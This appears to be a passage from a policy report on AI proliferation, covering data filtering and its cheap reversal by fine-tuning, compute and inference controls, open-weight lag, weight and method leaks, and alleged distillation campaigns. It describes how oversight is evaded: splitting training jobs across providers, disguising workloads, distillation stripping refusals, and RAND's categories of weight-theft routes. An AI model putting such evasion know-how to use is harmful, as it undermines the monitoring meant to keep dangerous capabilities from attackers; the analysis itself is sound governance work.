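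OpenAI's results support this concern. Most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking problems came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security. Any developer who wants a better programming assistant will try to fix these faults, and the improved model will probably be better at hacking too. The same applies to planning, which is useful for almost any long task.

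Filtering can't perfectly separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology either. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly weakened a model's ordinary chemistry and biology. A model can also infer some of what the filter removed. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from CITP, a policy centre at Princeton, examines Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model could still predict the effects of viral mutations to some extent, though far too poorly for reliable misuse. Filtering also leaves general reasoning intact, including the reasoning needed to work out why an experiment failed.

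### What would it cost to put the knowledge back?

RL cannot easily amplify an answer that a model almost never gives, so someone with a well-filtered model has to supply the missing facts, either in the prompt or through further training. Such training has taken very little compute in every published test. The table lists the most compute each team needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size or, for *Deep Ignorance*, the most the team tried.

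| Study | Model size | Subject left out | Further training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to bioweapons | 0.06% | Under $100 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | 0.4% | Under $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.0005% | Under $1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.01% | Under $1 |

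*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and barely affected their predictions for others, but fine-tuning restored almost all the lost performance. The paper also estimated the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data.

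In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. At regular intervals during pretraining, they trained the model to do worse on some of the medical text that the filter had removed. Restoring the knowledge then took 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. That was still only about 2 million tokens, which one H100 could process in about a minute. They counted the knowledge as restored once the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. This is easier than answering expert questions, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for *Deep Ignorance*.

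Larger models would cost more. If a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP needed between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of its pretraining compute, the chips would cost somewhere between $70,000 and $2 million at the prices given earlier. This is a long extrapolation from small models, and studies disagree on how the share changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that it falls as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rises, perhaps because they trained all their models on the same amount of data. A state or a large company could afford even the upper figure. Whether a small group with a million euros could afford it depends on where in the range the cost falls.

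Data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material they drew on cost its creators over $200,000, and that dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Models trained on more data might also need more of it. At the same 0.06 percent, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 was, would need about 8 billion tokens on the missing subject, roughly 50 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Nobody has tested whether the requirement grows in proportion to the pretraining data.

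The data are easier to get for some subjects than for others. Most protein sequences are in public databases, and anyone can still find the published papers that a filter removes from the training data. Someone determined could therefore restore most published knowledge through further training, given enough skill to choose the material and run the training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the possibility that AI agents will reduce the skill required. Unpublished results and practical laboratory experience are much harder to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to the most sensitive biological data as well as filtering it. They found some grounds for optimism, since their models needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well and did not simply generalise from other families.

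An attacker may not need to restore the filtered capability if another developer has released a similar model without a filter. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Filtering one open-weight model therefore gives little protection unless the developers of similar models filter theirs too.

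## Who can be kept out of each stage?

Filtering limits what a model knows, no matter who has it. The alternative is to keep particular people from getting something they need, such as chips for pretraining, tasks for post-training, or a place to run the finished model.

### Pretraining: chips and data centres

The supply of advanced chips is concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Below 7 nanometres, TSMC's only competitors were Samsung and Intel. This concentration gives American export controls much of their force. Ansari cites two experts on the controls. Belfield calls them "mostly successful" despite some re-export through third countries, while Cheung finds that Chinese-made chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The concentration may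 therefore not last.

The number of organisations that can pretrain a frontier model depends on the size of the run. At the earlier figure of about $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP an hour for an H100, a developer that wants to finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, needs

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{8.9 \times 10^{17} \times 2160}$$

The table applies this to the training totals in Epoch AI's database, which marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

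| Model | Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 260,000 |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,500 |

At least five developers could probably manage a training run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned more than OpenAI had, but their frontier labs shared it with other parts of the business. Amazon also had the hardware, since one campus it built for Anthropic held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI doesn't know how much computing power Amazon or Microsoft uses for its own models.

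Far more organisations could manage a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. Its 6.5 million chip-hours would cost about $13 million at $2 each, not counting the research behind it. Restricting chips can keep most actors out of the largest runs, but it does much less to stop someone from building a model comparable to the open-weight ones of early 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. So even frontier developers often train models on chips that another company owns. Both the developer and the chip owner could report a training run, and the owner could refuse to host it.

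### The other half of the world's AI chips

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation, assuming that chips take about three months to install after sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of this compute, and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta used about another 15 percent. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

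The chips outside the five developers probably serve smaller language-model companies, services that run open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. A hidden training run would be hard to find among them. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, finished in 90 days, would take about 52,000 H100s, or less than 1 percent of these chips. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about 0.04 percent. Legitimate work can also look similar. For example, the system that chooses posts for an Instagram feed is a large transformer, the same type of neural network as a language model.

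Watching the five leading developers would cover the largest training runs but miss most places where someone could train a smaller model or run a stolen one. To cover those places, a regulator would need information from the companies that own the remaining chips, including many companies not involved in frontier AI.

Keeping others out may become easier as the leaders' share of compute grows. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple that amount every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years. But the total would by then have grown 243-fold, so the compute outside the two companies would still be about 50 times greater than today. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this pace without an economic transformation. Even so, the example shows that a smaller share for everyone else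 need not mean fewer chips for a small group to rent.

### Post-training: rented chips, tasks and staff

Post-training is much harder to restrict by limiting access to chips. A single server with eight H100s could instruction-tune the larger Olmo model in three and a half days, and many ordinary businesses rent servers like that. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who argue that fine-tuning is too widespread for regulators to track. Long RL runs such as Cursor's are easier to notice, at least for a cloud provider that knows what to look for.

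Companies that sell training tasks could also check their buyers. This would be most useful in biology, where buyers can't easily make the tasks themselves, and least useful in programming, where they can. Skilled staff are scarce, but they change jobs and publish their methods, so their knowledge is hard to withhold for long.

### Scaffolds: software that nobody can recall

Nobody can keep attackers from using a scaffold whose code is public. Security professionals have good reasons to publish such tools, because they use them to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers have adopted "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for authorised testing that lets AI models carry out the steps of a cyberattack. Attackers reportedly used one such framework, Artex, to compromise the European Commission.

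Attackers can also write their own scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex one that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025. No supplier could have withheld that scaffold, but Anthropic could withdraw access to the model it used. Controlling scaffolds therefore mostly means controlling the model or the computers that run it.

### What a cloud provider can do

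Cloud providers already record, for billing and maintenance, which chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they draw. A provider can use these records to identify customers renting enough chips for a large training run, without reading their code or data.

Software can then try to distinguish training from other work. Training tends to keep many chips busy for long periods and move large amounts of data between them. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

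Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of each kind of job. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model, which is usually legal. RL may be even harder to recognise, because most of it looks like serving users.

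The provider can also ask who is behind an account, who ultimately owns the customer, and what the chips are for. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. If a customer refused to answer, the provider could limit the job or suspend the account.

Ansari rates each of twenty hardware-level controls as currently deployable, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. The table gives the ratings most relevant to keeping people away from compute.

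| Control | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Recognising AI training | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term with evasive ones | Little evidence about deliberate disguise |
| Checking who customers are | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Refusing or suspending customers | Currently deployable | Customers can move abroad or buy chips |
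| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term | Special equipment might deceive it |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Remote off-switches | Requires R&D | Many states would object |
| Limiting connections between chips | Speculative on the chip itself | New training methods need less communication |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time $t$ until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, at speed $c$, so the chip's distance $d$ must satisfy

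$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

A reply within four milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The network could help find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal how they were being used.

Counting operations on the chip would reveal more. The H100 already has counters that record its activity, but its designers built them for debugging, and the chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, regulators depend mainly on providers' records and customers' honesty.

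### Splitting a job to avoid notice

A customer can evade a provider's limit by dividing the work. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. In theory, someone could have divided the run into 58 jobs of $10^{22}$ FLOP each and spread them across providers, so that each provider saw only a small part. Providers would have to share information to detect this, which raises commercial and legal problems.

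Dividing a training run used to be inefficient because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods let them communicate much less often. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents, and one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. Ansari notes that it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. For now they are a bigger problem for controls on modest models than on the largest runs.

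### Inference: many places to run a model

Running a model takes fewer chips than training it, and more companies can provide them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty controls on inference, including usage records, output filters, rate limits and ways to shut down a service. It rates fifteen as "currently deployable", two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that it would stop a determined attacker.

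A second part of the survey asks which kinds of adversary each control could handle.

| Adversary | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| State-level user | 3 |
| State that runs the model itself | 0 |

The last row is zero because nearly all the controls depend on a cooperative operator. A state that has the weights and its own data centre can turn off the logging and filters. Three controls are still rated "partial" against such a state. One is rate limiting, on the grounds that the state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems too generous, since a state using a model for its own cyberattacks doesn't need commercial scale.

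The ratings involve a lot of judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed with five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. The broad result is still convincing because it follows from who controls the computer.

Cloud providers may also struggle to recognise misuse from how customers use computing power. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for unusual amounts of inference on tasks that benefit from it, such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but doubt that these amounts will always stand out. A thousand of AISI's long hacking runs would cost only around $10,000, an ordinary bill for a software company.

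Combining signals may work better. A provider could inspect selected logs only when a classifier detects likely misuse, the customer's computing use has risen sharply, and the customer's known business does not explain the increase. This is easier when the provider runs the model. A customer who rents bare machines may encrypt everything. Monitoring that work would need better confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the machine's operator but still allows limited checks.

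### The privacy and sovereignty objections

Monitoring inference intrudes on people more than monitoring training does, because inference records may contain someone's medical questions or private documents, while training records concern a company's use of chips. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring inference to surveillance of communications, and Ansari considers it unresolved whether privacy laws allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Goemans and colleagues report that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, considers even customer checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules and others.

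International enforcement is also difficult. A request might come from one country, go to a company based in a second, and run in a third on chips from a fourth. Remote off-switches would be especially contentious because they would give the few states that control chip production power over everyone else's computers. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but Ansari finds no detailed design for such a system.

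These objections are weaker for large training runs, which involve few customers and can be identified with little information about content. A requirement to report anyone who rents 50,000 chips for months would affect hardly any private individuals. Searching for a small group that runs a stolen or downloaded model would mean examining far more ordinary activity, with a much lower chance of success.

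### Open-weight models are the largest gap

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can reliably stop others from using them. A website can delete its copy, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model, but people who already have the file can keep and share it. *Beyond Training* points out that there is no shared system for monitoring a model that runs on a private computer, which leaves only controls on the hardware. Those help little when the owner already has enough chips.

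Controls on closed models therefore delay access to a capability only until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI estimates that this delay averaged four months from January to May 2026, equivalent to 8 points on its capability index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay seems longer in cybersecurity. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

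Government tests of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, gave similar results. AISI found it four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, while earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. It did better on narrow tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, and its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old. In its full assessment, CAISI also found that the model was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

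Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the smaller figures may understate the gap. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the recent evidence, but the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer.

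A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to fix software or prepare for new kinds of attack. But the delay starts when the closed model reaches the capability, not when regulators notice it. Better scaffolds and more inference compute can also shorten the delay.

The model's own refusals may offer little protection after that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the older closed models whose cyber performance they match. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't yet cover open models.

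Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to the same article. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different organisations, since a technology company with a skilled security team can put a new model to use quickly, while a hospital with outdated software may mostly face more attacks.

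Attackers are already getting around exclusion by using open models or by going through resellers that provide illicit access to models running on a company's servers. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Martin reports that the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the falling cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

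The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The attacks are evidence that efforts to keep ordinary cybercriminals out are failing, but not that attackers have obtained the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. A developer can cut off a reseller once it finds one, but an attacker who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

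## How does each stage leak?

Material that a developer never publishes can leak too. The weights are the most valuable thing to take because they contain the results of both pretraining and post-training, but they are also the hardest to take unnoticed. Methods, training tasks, scaffolds and the model's answers leak more easily.

### What there is to leak

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), estimates that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take about 44 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A data centre has much faster connections, so size alone won't stop a thief, but a large transfer gives the owner a chance to notice. Most staff never need to read the weights directly, since they can use software that runs the model for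 them.

Training methods are much smaller and more scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, describes methods ranging from a tuning trick that can be explained in a few sentences to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Some of the most important methods are very short. Experts at the report's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, on which today's language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call. Researchers keep methods in code, documents, chat messages and slides, and they take what they remember with them when they change jobs. A company's own AI coding assistant can also reveal restricted work to colleagues who shouldn't see it.

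Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals a method can use it to improve every model they build, if they have the chips, data and staff to apply it. Post-training methods require the least of these resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use them to improve publicly available base models.

| What leaks | Form and size | Who has it | Is one copy enough? | Can the developer recall it? |
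|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files of 64 gigabytes (Olmo 3) to several terabytes | The developer and any company that hosts the model | Yes, with chips to run it | No |
| Training methods | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Researchers, engineers, former staff, some suppliers | Yes, with chips, data and skilled staff | No |
| RL tasks and data | Thousands of separate tasks, graders and worked examples | The developer and its contractors | Yes, and part of a copy is useful too | No, but tasks lose value as models outgrow them |
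| Scaffold code | Tens of megabytes or less | The developer and often every customer who installs it | Yes, with access to a model | No |
| Behaviour seen through the service | Text, one answer at a time | Every customer | No, it usually takes thousands to millions of answers | It can close accounts but not retrieve the answers |

### The routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts and on past attacks against other kinds of organisation. It sorts them into nine groups:

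- running unauthorised code by exploiting software flaws
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example through a badly protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- intercepting data or getting into isolated networks
- physical access to equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people

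The experts judged only eight of the 38 attack routes to be feasible for states but not for criminal groups or insiders. They were least sure about the attacks specific to AI. A good defence against one of the nine categories of attack does little against the others, so a developer has to defend against all of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes by which training methods could leak, in the same nine groups. Six are new, including conversations that draw information out of employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and former staff. The experts in this study worried most about leaks through people. They thought even amateurs could exploit some routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend on the developer's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

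### Leaks of weights and of access

In the best-known leak of weights, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops and fine-tuning them. In 2024 RAND counted one, or perhaps two, irreversible leaks of a leading model. The other model it cites came from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its servers.

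No frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from its own servers, but that doesn't show that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to use it quietly.

Access to a model can also leak without its weights, in which case the developer can still lock unauthorised users out. The security company Halborn (2026) describes how such users gained access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release because it could find unknown software flaws.

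### Leaks of methods, tasks and code

American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 over AI trade secrets that allegedly went to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecution can punish the person who took the secrets, but the recipients would still know them.

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked its own scaffold when it published an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file. Companies usually scramble such code before shipping it, and this file let anyone unscramble it. VentureBeat (2026) reports that an outside programmer announced the discovery on X the same morning and that copies spread within hours. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the roughly 512,000 lines of code covered the agent's architecture, its connections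 to tools and its logic for carrying out tasks. Anthropic called the leak "human error, not a security breach". Days earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, the company had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos.

Anthropic quickly removed the package but could not get the code back. By then, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The developer pete-builds (2026), who kept a running log of the leak, counted over 8,000 takedown requests and noted that programmers were rewriting the code in other languages to avoid them.

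The leak probably helped competitors design products more than it helped them make models more capable. METR had tested Claude Code against a simple general-purpose scaffold running the same model and found no significant difference. The leaked code also contained no weights, so anyone who copied it still needed a model.

The breach at Mercor is more worrying for post-training, but what the hackers took is much less certain. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories. On 27 March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that connects software to AI services, and the infected versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.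 The claim that hackers took up to four terabytes comes from the extortion gang Lapsus$, and Mercor did not answer questions about it (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

About three of the four terabytes are video interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest is source code, according to the hackers and court filings. Material about AI laboratories would take up very little space. Because Mercor worked for several laboratories at once, the breach may have exposed how they select data and instruct the people who label it, as well as their training strategies. Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The breach led to a lawsuit on behalf of more than 40,000 people whose personal data may have leaked.

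Mercor recovered quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was seeking a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October, and that its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those customers may have concluded that little of value had leaked, or that they couldn't easily replace Mercor. No public evidence shows that a competitor has used the leaked material.

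### How distillation works

Distillation needs no break-in at all. A company sends a stronger model (the teacher) many prompts about the skills it wants, records the answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. If the teacher's answer to prompt $x$ consists of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

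where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to each token. The sum gets smaller as the teacher's answer becomes more likely. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, but with text that someone chose to teach a particular skill. It requires no access to the teacher's weights.

The method suits skills learned in post-training because the teacher's answers already contain the results of that training. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Collecting one correct solution then takes about ten million tokens and a way to recognise it. A teacher that usually gets the answer right can supply one in little more than 10,000 tokens. The student also learns from every token of that solution, whereas RL gives it only a score for the whole attempt. The teacher's developer has already paid for the search, the graders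 and most of the failed experiments.

Cai and colleagues found that a few dozen worked examples can also raise a small model's performance above what RL alone achieves. Distillation works for agents too, because a record of a completed task shows which tools the teacher used and in what order.

Distillation is much worse at passing on broad knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running about 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. A distiller therefore still needs a good base model, its own or someone else's.

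Reasoning also transfers badly when developers hide the teacher's full chain of thought, as they often do, because the student can't learn directly from steps missing from its training data. Customers can ask the teacher to explain its answer afterwards, but the explanation may not match the reasoning that produced the answer. When answers are hard to check, the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. It also learns little about situations that the prompts didn't cover, which may be one reason distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

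Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April memo that distillation can also strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios. A distiller that collects only helpful answers gives the student model no examples of refusing. For dangerous capabilities, losing the guardrails may matter more than the commercial loss, since the student's developer can then publish the model's weights.

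All of this costs little compared with building a frontier model. At $15 per million tokens, the price used earlier, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. The actual cost could be higher, because providers also charge for prompts, or lower, because the companies allegedly used shared subscriptions and discount resellers.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

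The table draws on the company-by-company account in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with some details from CyberScoop and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Skills it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, agent tasks |
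| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics, agent tasks, vision |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service, agent tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, data for RL |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Reasoning, coding, agent tasks |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Nearly everything in the last column is a skill that developers mainly improve in post-training. If the agencies are right, these companies did their own pretraining and used American models to save on the later stages.

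The agencies also allege that the companies avoided detection by spreading requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, some of which remove information that would identify the customer. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected its requests to it within 24 hours. The advice to American developers includes quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, but developers could mistake honest customers for distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much.

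### What the accused and the sceptics reply

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that an earlier ministry statement in July had both denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and defended the practice as widespread. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

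Several independent AI experts were also sceptical when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. They complained that the government had given no evidence, and pointed out that a model's outputs are not subject to copyright. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the public releases of Fable 5 and K3.

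Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5, since pretraining takes longer than the dates allow. But fine-tuning can take only days, as it did for Olmo, so the dates don't rule out some late training on Fable 5's answers. They are also irrelevant to the 17 other models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm in July that K3 had learned from American models, but on 30 September the company accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

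The dates also weaken the accusations against DeepSeek. The agencies link the campaign to the training of V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous after their release in December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the American models on the list, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later. They could have contributed to updated versions of V3 and R1, but not to the originals.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Paying for the answers would probably have been a small part of what the figure omits, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to much larger omissions. DeepSeek said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The agencies' complaint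 makes more sense if "cost" means what American companies originally spent on developing the skills.

The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

Two American developers and three agencies have reported large-scale distillation in some detail, so it is fairly well established that it took place, though all of them have an interest in the dispute. How much the Chinese companies gained is unknown, because measuring it would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which no outsider can do. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier with far less compute. The effort the companies allegedly put into distillation suggests that they find it valuable. It is probably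 not the core of their strategy, since they also pretrain large models and publish their own technical advances, but it may be the core of how some of them do post-training.

Distillation also involves a delay, because a company can't copy answers from a model it can't yet use. Distillation helps followers stay close behind the leader, but they need advances of their own to overtake it. A model kept for internal use is safe from outside distillers as long as nobody outside the developer has access.

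### Which stage leaks most?

The stages rank roughly as follows, from most to least likely to leak:

1. **Deployment.** Every answer reveals something about the model's behaviour, and competitors have allegedly collected answers by the million.
2. **Scaffolds.** Developers often install the code on customers' computers, and one packaging mistake exposed all of Claude Code.
3. **Post-training methods, tasks and data.** Staff and contractors at several companies handle them, and the answers a model gives can replace some of the data.
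4. **Pretraining methods and data.** These can leak in the same ways, but fewer outsiders have the chips to use them.
5. **Weights on the developer's own servers.** Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft.

The top of the list is the best supported, because distillation and scaffold leaks have happened publicly. The order of the third and fourth items rests mostly on expert judgement and a breach whose contents remain uncertain. Weights belong at the bottom for ordinary criminals and small groups, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether they belong there for the most capable states. Weights also move up the list once a developer gives copies to partners or customers, as the LLaMA and Mistral leaks showed.

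The order would be very different if it were based on the damage from a single leak. One stolen copy of the weights contains all of the model's capabilities. A stolen scaffold still needs a model, and a stolen training method still needs chips and staff. Even a successful distiller needs a base model and gets only part of what the teacher can do.

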